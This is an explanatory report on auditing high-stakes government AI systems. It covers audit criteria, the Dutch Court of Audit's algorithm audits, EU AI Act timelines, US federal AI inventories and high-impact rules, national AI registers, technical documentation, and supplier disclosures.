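# Auditing high-stakes government AI systems: records, access, testing and limits

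## What an audit of a government AI system must establish

Governments use computer programs to help decide who receives a benefit, who gets a residence permit and whom an inspector visits. Most of these programs do routine work, such as calculating a pension or matching a number plate to an address. Others estimate which claimants have probably made a false statement or where burglaries are likely next week, and newer ones draft letters or act on a case file by themselves. Officials could not do all this work by hand, but when a program makes an error, it tends to repeat it in thousands of cases.

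An audit of a government AI system is an independent check of a stated claim about the system against fixed criteria, using evidence. A system is auditable if its records and access arrangements let such a check reach a conclusion. This doesn't depend on how well the system works. An agency (the public body that uses the system) may treat every claimant correctly but be unable to prove it because nobody kept the logs, while a bad system may have the records and access an audit needs to find the fault.

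In *Can AI be Auditable?*, Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) distinguish auditability from transparency (how much information about a system people can get) and explainability (whether they can follow how it reaches its results). They argue that an auditor can examine a system that is neither very transparent nor very explainable if it has documentation, traceable data and logs, though transparency and explainability make the job easier. Some governments require auditability. Australia's technical standard for government AI, under the heading *Enable AI auditing*, requires agencies to provide "end-to-end auditability", which may include a log of each change to the system, recording who made it, on what authority and why.

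It also matters who does the audit. Internal auditors work for the agency or for the supplier that builds or sells the system. They can examine code and training data early, but Verma and colleagues note that outsiders rarely see their results and don't much trust them. External auditors include a state's own audit office, certification bodies, researchers and journalists. They are independent but often lack access to the code and data, and if they start after launch, the harm may already have happened.

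### Four kinds of system and how they enter a decision

The oldest kind of system applies written rules. For Dutch housing benefit, programmers turned the statute into decision rules, which an auditor can compare with the law. Even a simple system like this can be large. The payment system that holds these rules calculates 15.8 billion euros of allowances a year for 5.7 million households, according to ministers' answers to parliament in the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2022).

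A trained scoring model is a learned model, a program whose behaviour comes from numbers fitted to data rather than rules written by a person. Its makers use a fitting procedure to adjust the numbers until the scores match the known outcomes of past cases as closely as possible. The finished model scores each new case, and the agency sets the threshold above which a score triggers some action. Except in the smallest models, an auditor learns little from reading the numbers. The Dutch police, for example, have a learned model that uses local features and past crime reports to forecast where certain offences are likely.

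A language model is a learned model that produces text. It may summarise a claimant's file or draft a refusal letter, and it influences the decision through what the official reads. There may be no score or threshold to record, and an official who relies on a summary may never see a fact it left out. An agent is software in which a model chooses actions and carries them out, such as requesting a document or changing a file. The auditor needs a record of what an agent did as well as what it wrote.

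European law now makes nearly the same distinctions. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added an annex to the AI Act. The annex has separate codes for rule-based systems, machine learning, generative AI and "emerging" technologies including agents, so that a body applying to assess AI systems has to name the types it will assess.

An auditor cannot tell from the technique alone how much a system decides. *Algoritmes getoetst* (2022), a report by the Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer), describes one full process from application to decision. During the pandemic, businesses applied for help with their fixed costs, and a risk model compared what they declared with data such as their tax returns. If the model rated an application low-risk, the agency approved it automatically and the money arrived within five days. High-risk applications went to an official, with notes on what to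 look at. Only an official could refuse an application, but most of the businesses that got money never dealt with a person. The Court classed this risk model as technically simple, so an auditor cannot tell from the name "risk model" whether anything was learned from data. With passport photographs, an official first inspects the picture, software then advises on its quality, and the official decides.

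### What an audit may ask

A hypothetical benefits office receives 100,000 claims a year. A trained model from an outside supplier scores each claim, and the office flags 2,000 of them for investigation. Flagged claimants wait longer for their money and have to produce documents, and some lose the benefit. An auditor could ask the office at least five different questions.

An audit must establish whether the use is lawful. The office needs a legal basis for scoring people with these data for this purpose, and using even an accurate model can be unlawful. The Dutch benefits department stopped a model of this type in July 2020 because it did not meet data protection requirements. The country's data protection authority had found that the model's use of nationality was illegal and discriminatory.

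An audit must establish whether the system works. At a minimum, investigators should find more wrong claims among the 2,000 flagged ones than among 2,000 drawn at random. The audit must separately establish whether the system treats groups fairly, because a model can do better than random selection overall and still send far more honest people from one group to the investigators. The Court of Audit gives an example. If an agency used to pursue undeclared cohabitation harder than other types of fraud, that fraud will be overrepresented in the data, and a model trained on them will become good at finding it. If mostly women commit this fraud, women will then face more checks, which will turn up more offences by women.

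The auditor may instead pick a single person's claim and check whether the decision happened as recorded, including which version of the model produced the score, what data it used, and whether an official opened the file. Dutch passport offices archive the version of the photo software with each use, so that someone can later trace which official used which version to make a decision. The last question is whether the claimant can contest the outcome, which depends on whether they learn that a score played a part, receive reasons, and can reach someone with the power to change the decision.

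Answering one of these questions does not answer the others, so an office that announces it has "passed an audit" has said little unless it also says which question the audit addressed.

### Making a claim checkable

In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao and colleagues (2026) call a claim auditable if it specifies four things before anyone looks at evidence: the criteria (a policy and its version), the scope (which actions, over what period), the records that would settle it, and the decision rule that turns those records into a verdict. The records must be obtainable and have named writers. The definition's structure comes from professional assurance work, where a practitioner asks before accepting a job whether the criteria are suitable and the evidence obtainable. Zhao and colleagues wrote it for agents, but it also applies to a scoring model with little change.

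"Our system is fair" has none of the four. The benefits office could replace it with something like this:

| Element | A version an auditor can check |
|---|---|
| Criteria | Fairness policy, version 2: among claimants whose claims were correct, the model flags people born abroad at no more than 1.2 times the rate for people born in the country |
| Scope | All 100,000 claims that version 3 of the model scored in 2025 |
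| Records and writers | Score log (the supplier's software); investigation results (the investigators); full checks on a random sample of unflagged claims (a separate team); country of birth (the population register) |
| Decision rule | Supported if the whole 95% confidence interval for the ratio lies at or below 1.2, contradicted if it all lies above, otherwise undecidable |

The rewritten claim is much narrower than the slogan, and someone has to justify the figure of 1.2. It also requires checking a random sample, because the office knows whether an individual claim was correct only if someone checked it. Without that sample, the third row is missing data and the office cannot determine whether the rewritten claim is true.

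The three verdicts in the last row come from Zhao and colleagues, who define them for a different type of claim, one stating that every action in scope met a policy. Their definitions leave sampling aside, so a claim about rates needs its own statistical rule. One claim that fits their definition is "In 2025 an official reviewed every flagged claim before the office stopped a payment." A single stopped payment contradicts this claim if an authenticated record shows that the office stopped it and the review log is complete for the period but holds no review of it. To find the claim supported, the auditor needs evidence that the records captured every stopped payment, and a prior review for each. Otherwise the claim is undecidable, and the auditor names the missing record. If the review log for March disappeared in a data migration, the auditor cannot report that officials skipped the March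 reviews. The auditor reports instead that nobody can now tell whether the reviews took place, and lists the lost log as a separate finding.

Zhao and colleagues compare two possible histories to prove that support is much harder to reach than contradiction. In one, the office stopped 140 payments and an official reviewed each. In the other, it stopped one more without a review and left it out of its log. An auditor who reads only that log sees the same entries in both histories and must give the same verdict, but "supported" would be wrong in the second. The auditor therefore needs a record that the office does not write, such as the bank's. The proof assumes that the outside record-keeper is accurate and beyond the office's control, which would itself need checking in a real government. The paper's worked case, about an agent that sends emails, is constructed for teaching, and nobody has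 yet tested the method on a live system.

### The Dutch audit of nine algorithms

When the Netherlands Court of Audit first examined algorithms, the Dutch government had no set of basic requirements to audit them against. The Court drew up its own in consultation with government bodies and published them with its report *Understanding algorithms* (2021). The framework covers governance and accountability, model and data, privacy, and IT management (who can access the system, who can change the code, and whether backups work). Ethical principles apply across all four areas.

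In 2022 the Court applied the framework to nine algorithms then in use. It chose algorithms that had a large effect on people or businesses and a high chance of careless use, and that covered several fields and techniques. The Court said that this selection does not support conclusions about the government as a whole.

| Organisation | What the algorithm does | Technique | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
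| Driver testing office | Decides in part on medical fitness to drive | Decision tree | Met requirements |
| Judicial collection agency | Matches traffic fines to addresses | Data exchange | Met requirements |
| Benefits Intelligence Agency | Sends municipalities signals about welfare payments | Data exchange | Met requirements |
| Enterprise agency | Decides in part on pandemic support | Risk classification | Failed, mainly on IT management |
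| Benefits department | Decides in part on housing benefit | Decision tree | Failed, mainly on IT management |
| Social Insurance Bank | Decides in part on state pensions | Decision tree | Failed, mainly on IT management |
| Migration directorate | Searches for earlier registrations of a foreign national | Search function | Failed on several counts |
| Identity data office | Assesses passport photographs | Image recognition | Failed on several counts |
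| Police | Forecasts where and when crime is likely | Learned model | Failed on several counts |

In *Experiences on Auditing Algorithms and Artificial Intelligence in the Dutch Government*, Van Noordt and Meijer-van Leijsen, who both work at the Court, describe how it reaches such results. The auditors use documents and interviews to rate each control (a measure against a risk) as effective, partly effective or ineffective. They then judge the remaining risk, which may be lower because of context or other safeguards. In the 2022 audit, a system failed if a high risk remained on even one important element.

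*An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (Netherlands Court of Audit, 2022) found that three of the nine algorithms passed. All three were technically simple, and both complex algorithms failed. The identity data office had outsourced its photo software under a contract with no clear terms about the algorithm, and could not check whether the software still worked as intended. Six of the nine organisations did not know which staff had access to their algorithm and its data.

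This audit examined controls, so it established less about outcomes than the pass marks suggest. Most of the organisations had never looked for bias, so the Court could not rule out that some of the algorithms disadvantaged particular groups. In Zhao and colleagues' terms, the fairness question remained undecidable. A pass also did not show that a system worked. The Benefits Intelligence Agency passed, yet that October the government told parliament, in the same list of answers, that it had no figures on how often municipalities followed up the agency's signals or whether the signals were correct.

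In *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022), the Netherlands Court of Audit found the police and migration replies "particularly worrying". The justice minister disputed this description of the police. He answered that the Court had rated 23 of their measures effective, and that most of the weaker ratings concerned measures the police had taken but not documented well enough. The Court's framework counts a missing record against the agency, whereas Zhao and colleagues' rule leaves the question open. The Court's rule seems better for an audit of controls, since an agency that cannot show its periodic tests to an auditor probably cannot learn much from them itself. But it means that some of the fails in 2022 reflected missing evidence rather than missing measures, and a reader of the table cannot tell which.

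The Court has audited algorithms every year since, three a year according to the *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025), a letter from the responsible state secretary to parliament. DutchNews' *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (2024) reports that the Court found in October 2024 that the central government was using or had tried out 433 AI systems and had not properly assessed the risks of about half of them. At three audits a year, the Court will not get through them all. The organisations themselves put most of their systems in the "minimal risk" class, but the Netherlands Court of Audit's *AI deployed chiefly to increase efficiency of internal processes* (2024) warns that this does not make them free of risk.

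### The EU AI Act and its dates

The Dutch auditors had to write their own criteria. For many systems in the European Union, the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, will supply them, though later than planned. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and sorts systems by risk. It bans some practices and sets the strictest requirements for high-risk systems, with lighter disclosure requirements for some others, such as chatbots, and separate rules for general-purpose models. US federal rules have a category comparable to high-risk, called "high-impact". One group of high-risk systems under the Act covers the uses listed in Annex III, including law enforcement, education, employment and public services such as welfare. The other is AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices.

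The supplier of a high-risk system (the "provider" in the Act) must manage risks, govern the training data, write technical documentation, and build in automatic logging and human oversight. The agency (the "deployer") has duties when using the system. These duties do not include an independent audit of a benefits model. Outside assessors, called notified bodies, currently assess only the biometric systems among the uses listed in Annex III, and suppliers of the other listed systems assess their own.

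The bans have applied since 2 February 2025 and the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. The high-risk duties were due to apply on 2 August 2026 for Annex III uses and on 2 August 2027 for AI in products. Technical standards and national authorities were not ready, and in July 2026 the European Union moved the dates to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products.

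Under Article 111(2) as amended, a high-risk system that was on the market or in service before the new date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. If the system is intended for public authorities, suppliers and agencies must bring it into compliance by 2 August 2030 even if its design has not changed. The law firm Cooley lists 2030 as the new deadline for public-authority systems generally, but the provision is in the paragraph on existing systems and, on its natural reading, does not apply to new ones.

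If the invented benefits office is in an EU country and its model went into service in 2025, the high-risk duties will apply to it from August 2030, provided the design stays the same. By then the office will have scored roughly half a million claims. A significant redesign in 2028 would make the duties apply from that point, and a new model first used in 2028 would have to comply from its first day.

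## Registers of the systems in use

An auditor can check a benefits office's scoring model only if the auditor knows it exists. The Netherlands Court of Audit examines three algorithms a year, and it can pick the riskiest three only if someone has listed all the algorithms in use. Auditors also need a list to verify an agency's claim that it has tested all its fraud models, because they have to know how many the agency has.

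Governments publish lists of the AI systems they use, called registers or inventories. *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato, 2026) reports that Amsterdam and Helsinki were the first cities to do so, in September 2020, and that an international count had reached 69 registers by 2024. It also cites research showing that both cities listed mostly uncontroversial uses and left out welfare fraud detection and predictive policing, the systems an auditor would want to see first.

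### Who reports, and what counts as AI

In the United States, a 2022 law, the Advancing American AI Act, requires each federal agency to compile an annual inventory of the AI systems it uses. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets the rules in memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). Agencies send the inventory to OMB and post a public version. The Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies are exempt from the inventory, and none of the memorandum applies to AI inside national security systems.

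The totals have grown quickly. *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), by the federal audit office GAO, counted about 1,200 current and planned uses at 20 agencies. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, puts the 2024 figure at more than 1,700, and *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance* (Froude, 2026) cites a count of over 3,000 for 2025. Some of the increase comes from better reporting, so it is not a direct measure of growth in use.

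Jurisdictions define AI differently. OMB includes any learned model, however simple, and excludes programs that only follow rules written by people. Peljto and colleagues point out that the European Commission's non-binding guidelines on the AI Act include expert systems built from hand-written knowledge, but give logistic regression (a short formula that turns a weighted sum of facts about a case into a probability) as an example of something that is not AI. If the benefits office's model is a logistic regression, it belongs in an American inventory but may fall outside a European one. An American inventory would also leave out the Dutch program that calculates housing benefit from the statute, although an error in that program could affect far more households than most learned models do.

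### The American test for high-impact use

OMB requires safeguards only for high-impact uses. A use is high-impact if the agency relies on the AI's output as "a principal basis" for what it decides or does, and the consequences for one of the following are significant, material, legal or binding:

- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy
- access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programs
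- access to critical government resources or services
- human health and safety
- critical infrastructure or public safety
- strategic assets, including classified information

OMB adds that a use can be high-impact whether or not a human oversees the decision. It presumes that 15 kinds of use are high-impact, including risk assessments of individuals by law enforcement, immigration decisions and the detection of benefit fraud. The benefits office's model would fall under the last of these.

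An agency must follow seven minimum practices for a high-impact use:

1. Test the system before deployment. An agency that cannot see the code or the model may send it inputs and observe the outputs, or hand test data to the supplier and receive the results.
2. Write an impact assessment that covers the purpose, the data, the costs and the effects on privacy and civil rights. Someone in the agency who did not work on the system reviews it, and an official signs to accept the risk.
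3. Monitor the system in use for changes and harm.
4. Train the people who operate it.
5. Provide human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe.
6. Give affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate".
7. Let users and the public give feedback.

The reviewer in the second practice works for the agency, so this is an internal review, not an independent audit. The 2024 version of OMB's rules also explicitly required agencies to assess whether a system performed worse for some demographic groups, but the 2025 version does not repeat this requirement, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026).

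Agencies had 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document the practices. If a high-impact use does not comply, the agency must "safely discontinue" it. Agencies can lawfully avoid this in three ways. A pilot is exempt if it is limited in scale and duration and the agency's chief AI officer certifies it. The officer may also waive a practice after finding in writing, from a risk assessment of that system, that compliance would increase the overall risk to safety or rights or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must recertify each waiver every year and report it to OMB within 30 days. An agency can also determine that a presumed high-impact use does not meet the definition. An official documents this determination for the chief AI officer, and OMB sees the document if it asks. The agency must publish a summary of each waiver and each determination, with its justification,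 as far as law and government policy allow.

### The deadline of 3 April 2026

For *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done and compared their answers with the published inventories.

| Agency | Position shortly after the deadline |
|---|---|
| Labor | Reported full compliance; listed one high-impact use, a tool that strips personal information from documents |
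| Veterans Affairs | Filled in the compliance fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses; retired four others or moved them back to pre-deployment |
| NASA | Reported that its one high-impact use had proper safeguards, but its inventory showed unfinished monitoring and no completed independent review |
| State | Retired one high-impact use; gave no information on appeals for the other two |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Relabelled a records system as not high-impact; its one deployed high-impact use did not yet meet every requirement |
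| Energy | Relabelled both of its deployed high-impact uses, which were Microsoft Copilot tools at a national laboratory |
| Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice, Homeland Security | Posted no updated inventory |

Relabelling isn't necessarily evasion, since a general office assistant such as Copilot may well not be the principal basis for any decision about anyone. But agencies write all the entries themselves, and a completed field shows only that somebody reported a test, which is weaker evidence than the test itself.

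FedScoop found hardly any waivers. The one it described was for a Department of Energy document search tool, which needed no waiver because the department had already labelled it as not high-impact. I would expect this pattern from the rules, since a waiver requires yearly paperwork and a report to OMB, much more than a new label does.

In October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) made it easier to waive its own AI rules. According to FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (2026), the department's new directive lets its chief AI officer waive any of the directive's requirements, including the bans on prohibited uses.

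### Homeland Security's inventory

DHS runs the immigration and border agencies, and its AI inventory has received more scrutiny than any other. In January 2026 the inventory listed more than 200 uses, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026). Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026) found that law enforcement was the most common purpose.

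GAO reviewed this inventory in February 2026 and found that it contained the required information. As EconoTimes explains, GAO checked only the contents of the filing and did not establish whether any tool is accurate or what effects it has. One entry covers Mobile Fortify, an app that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) officers use to photograph people and identify them by face or fingerprint. ICE states in the entry that it does not own, train, test or evaluate the matching models, which Customs and Border Protection (CBP) operates. Asked about monitoring for harm to privacy and civil rights, ICE answers that "sufficient monitoring protocols have been established". The entry gives no monitoring results and no error rate, so an auditor would have to ask CBP how often the app identifies the wrong person.

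DHS missed the April deadline and posted its update in July. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) compared it with the January version. CBP had downgraded a mobile identity tool for travellers to "presumed high-impact but determined not" without giving a reason, and had deleted the tool's safeguard information. ICE had moved a licence-plate tool back to "pilot", though it had been operational since September 2025, and had also emptied its safeguard fields. An ICE translation tool used in immigration interviews had been live since June 2025, although the January inventory listed it as not yet deployed. The Transportation Security Administration upgraded one screening tool to high-impact, and ICE retired its "Hurricane Score", which had rated from one to five how likely a person was to abscond.

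*DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (Levinson-Waldman and Stafford, 2026) argues that DHS and ICE have not met even the current administration's minimal standards, and that the public cannot use the inventory to assess the risks of particular systems. This criticism is compatible with GAO's finding, because GAO reviewed the January version and checked whether information was present. The unexplained CBP downgrade supports the criticism, since OMB asks agencies to publish their justifications.

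An earlier audit by the department's inspector general, cited by EconoTimes, found that DHS had left 66 uses in its internal inventory off the public one without formal justification.

### The British standard

The UK government launched its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard in 2021 and made it mandatory for central government departments in 2024. The standard covers algorithmic tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that interact with the public directly. Each record describes what the tool does, why the department uses it, who is responsible, what data it needs and what the risks are. Departments may withhold information for reasons such as national security, or where publishing it would help people cheat a fraud check.

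Purchasing data offer a rough check on whether such a register is complete. Open Rights Group's *ORG and MPs call for public sector use of AI to be regulated* (2026) cites a figure of about 1,500 public AI contracts, worth £3.35 billion. This does not equal the number of records the register should hold, because bodies outside the mandatory scope also buy AI, a contract may cover several tools, and many tools do not influence decisions about the public. But an auditor can use the contracts to identify suppliers and buyers to ask about.

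### Studies of the Canadian and German registers

Canada released its first federal AI Register in November 2025. In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) analysed all 409 entries, which came from 42 of the more than 200 federal bodies. They counted the structured fields and then coded the descriptions by hand, using a framework covering the algorithm, the administrative process around it and the discretion left to officials. One researcher did the first coding and the team settled disagreements by discussion. They did not calculate how often independent coders would agree, so the counts are more reliable than the interpretations.

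About 86% of the systems are for government employees, and 44% were still in development. Almost a quarter of the entries do not specify what data the system uses. Entries tend to describe technical capabilities and expected savings, and seldom explain how staff learn to use a tool or what they should do when it is wrong. The border agency's name-matching system, which flags high-risk travellers, draws on 28 banks of personal data, more than any other system in the register. Yet its entry has almost nothing on how officers review the flags. Few systems have a completed impact assessment, although a federal directive requires one for automated decision systems. Das and colleagues looked for Chinook, a tool that immigration officers use to process visa and permit applications, and did not find it under that name. It may be listed under another name, but an outsider who knows only the usual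 one cannot tell.

Germany has no comprehensive federal register. Peljto and colleagues turned a published proposal for one into checklists and applied them to two existing platforms, using only what any visitor could see. They marked each item as fulfilled, partly fulfilled, unfulfilled or impossible to check from outside. The overall scores mean little because the items carry equal weight, so a missing logo counts as much as a missing account of effects on fundamental rights.

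Plattform Lernende Systeme mainly presents research and industry projects and publishes no risk information. Marktplatz der KI-Möglichkeiten ("marketplace of AI opportunities") covers public administration, and in May 2026 it listed 115 active systems and 205 that were planned or being phased out. Entry is voluntary. The marketplace has fields for data protection impact assessments, but they were empty for every system that Peljto and colleagues analysed, with no explanation. They found no systems from the federal police forces.

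An auditor who sees an empty field in a register can ask the agency for the missing assessment, but nothing in the register would prompt a question about a system with no entry.

### The EU database

Article 71 of the AI Act provides for a single EU database of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III. Suppliers register their systems, and public agencies register their use of them. Annex VIII sets the fields, which include the supplier, the system's purpose and operating logic, its status, and details of any certificate. Entries for systems used in law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control go into a section closed to the public.

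The database was not yet public when Peljto and colleagues checked in February 2026. The delay to the high-risk duties also limits what it can contain for some time. For example, the benefits office's 2025 model may not have to appear there until August 2030.

### Agencies that classify themselves

Defenders of registers argue that they discourage misuse and take little work, since an entry is only a form and requires far less effort than an audit. An official who has to write down a system's purpose and legal basis may notice that it lacks one. Peljto and colleagues cite a Dutch study by Nieuwenhuizen (2024), which found that registration had a disciplining effect and made civil servants reflect on whether a system was justified. Registers can also improve with repetition. Just Security's *A Start for AI Transparency at DHS with Room to Grow* credits DHS with expanding its inventory from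 67 entries in 2023 to 158 active uses in the next edition, with more detail on each. Several American agencies retired or paused tools around the April deadline, though the inventories rarely give the reason, and the deadline came with a duty to stop use, which most registers lack.

The same Dutch study found that more than half of municipalities had registered nothing, and that only 5% of entries included a fundamental rights assessment. Filling in a form takes little effort partly because nobody checks it. In 2023 GAO found incomplete or inaccurate data in the inventories of 15 of the 20 agencies that reported uses. In a separate review of DHS's cybersecurity tools, GAO found that one of the two listed AI uses was not AI. It recommended that the department verify its entries, and DHS has since arranged to do so. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that 16 of the 19 agencies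 that received recommendations in 2023 had not carried them out by July 2025.

Self-classification is the harder problem, because the agency that would have to meet the strict category's requirements also decides whether the category applies. The dispute is over when an AI's output counts as the "principal basis" for a decision. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, advised agencies that AI used to evaluate job applicants is generally not high-impact. According to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026), OPM reasons that an official who independently reviews the data and the logic before adopting the AI's work supplies the justification for the decision. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology objects that a tool which summarises and recommends candidates can strongly influence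 the outcome and still be subject to none of the safeguards. Froude similarly says that DHS avoids the strict category by pointing to human review.

OPM's argument is sound if the review is independent. That depends on what officials do with the output each day, which an agency can leave unmeasured when it declares a use low-impact. The declaration also removes the duty to test and monitor, which might have produced evidence of whether the review is independent.

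Outside reviews can challenge what an agency reports about its own AI systems. The Small Business Administration had identified no high-impact uses and had omitted from its inventory a pilot to detect fraud in pandemic loans. In September 2026 its inspector general reported on the pilot. According to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026), managers maintained that the pilot was not high-impact even though the model might flag loans as fraudulent. The inspector general disagreed, and the agency accepted all six recommendations in the report.

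An auditor should test a register's accuracy, starting with whether it lists every system in use. Contract and payment records make a good second list because different people keep them for different reasons. If a benefits office's register has 12 systems and its payment records point to 15, with 9 on both lists, the office has at least 18. If being on one list made a system neither more nor less likely to be on the other, the estimated total would be 12 × 15 ÷ 9 = 20, which leaves two systems on neither list. The true number could well be higher, since a tool that the office's staff built without a contract and never registered is likely to be missing from both lists.

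## Technical documentation and supplier contracts

Once auditors know that a system exists, they ask for the documents that explain what it is for, how its makers built it and how it performed in tests. These documents are most useful if the agency and the supplier wrote them before the system went into use. They then commit both parties to a purpose, a threshold and an expected error rate, which an auditor can compare with later results. Documents written after a complaint are less useful because the people writing them already know which answers will look good.

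### The file before first use

The EU AI Act requires the supplier of a high-risk system to write technical documentation before the system goes on the market or into service, and to keep it up to date. Annex IV lists the contents. For the invented benefits office, a full file might look like this:

| Part of the file | What the office's file might contain | Where the AI Act asks for it |
|---|---|---|
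| Legal basis and purpose | The section of benefits law that permits scoring; selecting claims for investigation, and no other use | Annex IV, point 1, asks for the purpose but not the agency's legal basis |
| Data sources and gaps | 60,000 past claims that investigators checked; no outcomes for claims nobody checked | Point 2(d) |
| Design choices | The model predicts whether an investigator will find an error, as a stand-in for whether the claim is wrong | Point 2(b) |
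| Threshold | The office flags scores above 0.83, because its investigators can handle 2,000 cases a year | No separate item |
| Test results | Signed and dated reports, with the share of honest claimants flagged in each group | Points 2(g) and 3 |
| Known failures | The model often flags correct claims from people with several short jobs | Point 3 |
| Version history | Version 3 replaced version 2 in January 2025, after refitting on newer claims | Points 1 and 6 |
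| Human oversight plan | Investigators may close a flagged case without contacting the claimant | Points 2(e) and 3 |

Annex IV leaves out the legal basis because it describes the supplier's product, whereas the legal basis concerns the agency's use of it. The threshold can be missing for the same reason. If the supplier delivers a model that produces scores between 0 and 1 and the office sets the threshold at 0.83, the supplier's file may not mention that number, although it determines who waits longer for their money. Auditors also need to know why the office chose it. If the aim was to match investigators' workload, auditors cannot infer from the threshold how likely a flagged claim is to be wrong.

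Under Article 18, the supplier must keep the documentation available to the national authorities for ten years after the system goes on the market or into service. The agency receives only the instructions for use, which are less detailed. Article 18 does not entitle the agency to the full file, so it needs that right in its contract. The ten years can also end while the system is still in use. If the agency first used a system in January 2028 and was still using it in 2039, the supplier could already have thrown away the documents from the launch.

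### The agency's own impact assessment

The agency has a document of its own to write, the fundamental rights impact assessment in Article 27. Public bodies must complete one before they first use most of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III. The benefits office would have to describe:

- the process in which it will use the model, for how long and how often
- the groups of people whom the model is likely to affect
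- the specific harms they could suffer
- how officials will oversee the model
- what the office will do if harm occurs, including how people can complain

The office then reports the results to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act, but doesn't need its approval. It may rely on an earlier assessment of a similar case or on one from the supplier. Reusing an assessment saves work, but a supplier that has sold the same model to ten offices may know little about this office's claimants. Article 27 has no scale for rating the answers, so an office can describe a serious harm in full and still use the system.

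### Canada's points system

Canada rates the impact of automated decision systems on a scale. The Treasury Board's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires federal departments to fill in a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, for systems that make or support administrative decisions, first when design begins and again before the system goes into production.

Some questions measure risk and cover the project, the algorithm, the decision, its effects and the data. A department adds one point, for example, if the effects of a decision are reversible and four if they are irreversible. It also adds points if the algorithm is a trade secret. Other questions measure mitigation, such as whether the department has consulted outsiders or has a documented process for testing the data for bias. In the version with 65 risk questions and 41 mitigation questions, the maximum scores are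 169 and 75. The calculation has three steps:

1. Add up the risk points to get the raw score.
2. Add up the mitigation points. If they come to at least 80% of the maximum, deduct 15% from the raw score.
3. Divide the result by the maximum risk score. The percentage gives the impact level.

| Level | Share of maximum | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | The system may decide without a person; no peer review |
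| II | 26–50% | The system may decide without a person; a qualified expert reviews it, and applicants get a plain-language notice |
| III | 51–75% | As for level II, but a person makes the final decision, staff must complete training, and the head of the department approves the system |
| IV | 76–100% | As for level III, with stricter peer review and approval by the Treasury Board |

Suppose the benefits office's model scores 95 of 169 risk points, or 56%, which puts it at level III. If the office's mitigation answers earn 60 of the 75 points, exactly 80%, the office deducts 15% from the risk score. That leaves about 81 points, or 48%, which moves the model to level II, where a person no longer has to make the final decision. With 59 mitigation points, the model would have stayed at level III.

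A department whose score is near the boundary between two levels has a reason to answer generously. An auditor can check whether each safeguard that earned points exists, then repeat the calculation without the missing ones. A purely descriptive assessment does not allow this recalculation. But the points are policy choices, and the arithmetic does not show that a level III system is more harmful than a level II system.

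### What suppliers disclose when governments ask

The agency depends on its supplier for much of the file. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) examined how suppliers answer a government's questions when they are free to say little. The GovAI Coalition, a group of American state and local governments, asks suppliers to complete a FactSheet with 23 open-ended questions about a product. The researchers collected 39 completed sheets and interviewed 19 people, nine from suppliers and ten from public bodies. Two researchers separately scored the sheets on a three-point scale, using a published rubric from the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), and settled disagreements by discussion.

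Suppliers did best at describing what their product was for, with 16 of the 39 getting the top score. On training data, 22 got the lowest score. One wrote only that it had used "tens of thousands of images". Even the better answers rarely identified the population behind the data; a supplier of permit software, for instance, mentioned past municipal files without naming the municipalities. Twenty-one sheets contained no performance results, though 18 of those named a measure such as accuracy. None of the suppliers that reported results had tested on a public dataset, so nobody could repeat the test.

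One supplier reported "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". A figure like this is hard to use even if it is true. If 5% of the claims at a benefits office are wrong, a program that never flags anyone is right about 95% of them.

The interviews help explain the gaps. The coalition publishes completed sheets in a searchable registry. Several suppliers treated theirs as advertising, and worried about competitors and legal exposure. Some officials did not want technical detail, and the coalition's review mostly checks that a sheet is complete. Kuehnert and colleagues conclude that a FactSheet works better as the start of a conversation than as an assessment. The suppliers answered voluntarily, and many of their answers were public, so the sample does not show that these suppliers had no test results or would refuse them to a customer who insisted.

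Better documentation templates might help a little. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, is drafting voluntary templates for public documentation of datasets and models. The draft is Amironesei and Dunietz's *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (2026), also known as AI 300-1. NIST took comments until September 2026 and plans to submit a later version to the private-sector committee that represents the United States in international AI standards.

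The templates do not cover whole systems. Amironesei and Dunietz define a model as its architecture and fitted parameters, which excludes the filters that many suppliers put around a language model to block certain outputs. They chose this scope because practice in documenting whole systems is less mature and they found no principled way to include some components without including them all. According to CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*, CDT objected to the exclusion in its comments to NIST, arguing that many of the most significant risks come from how components interact and that research frameworks for documenting systems already exist.

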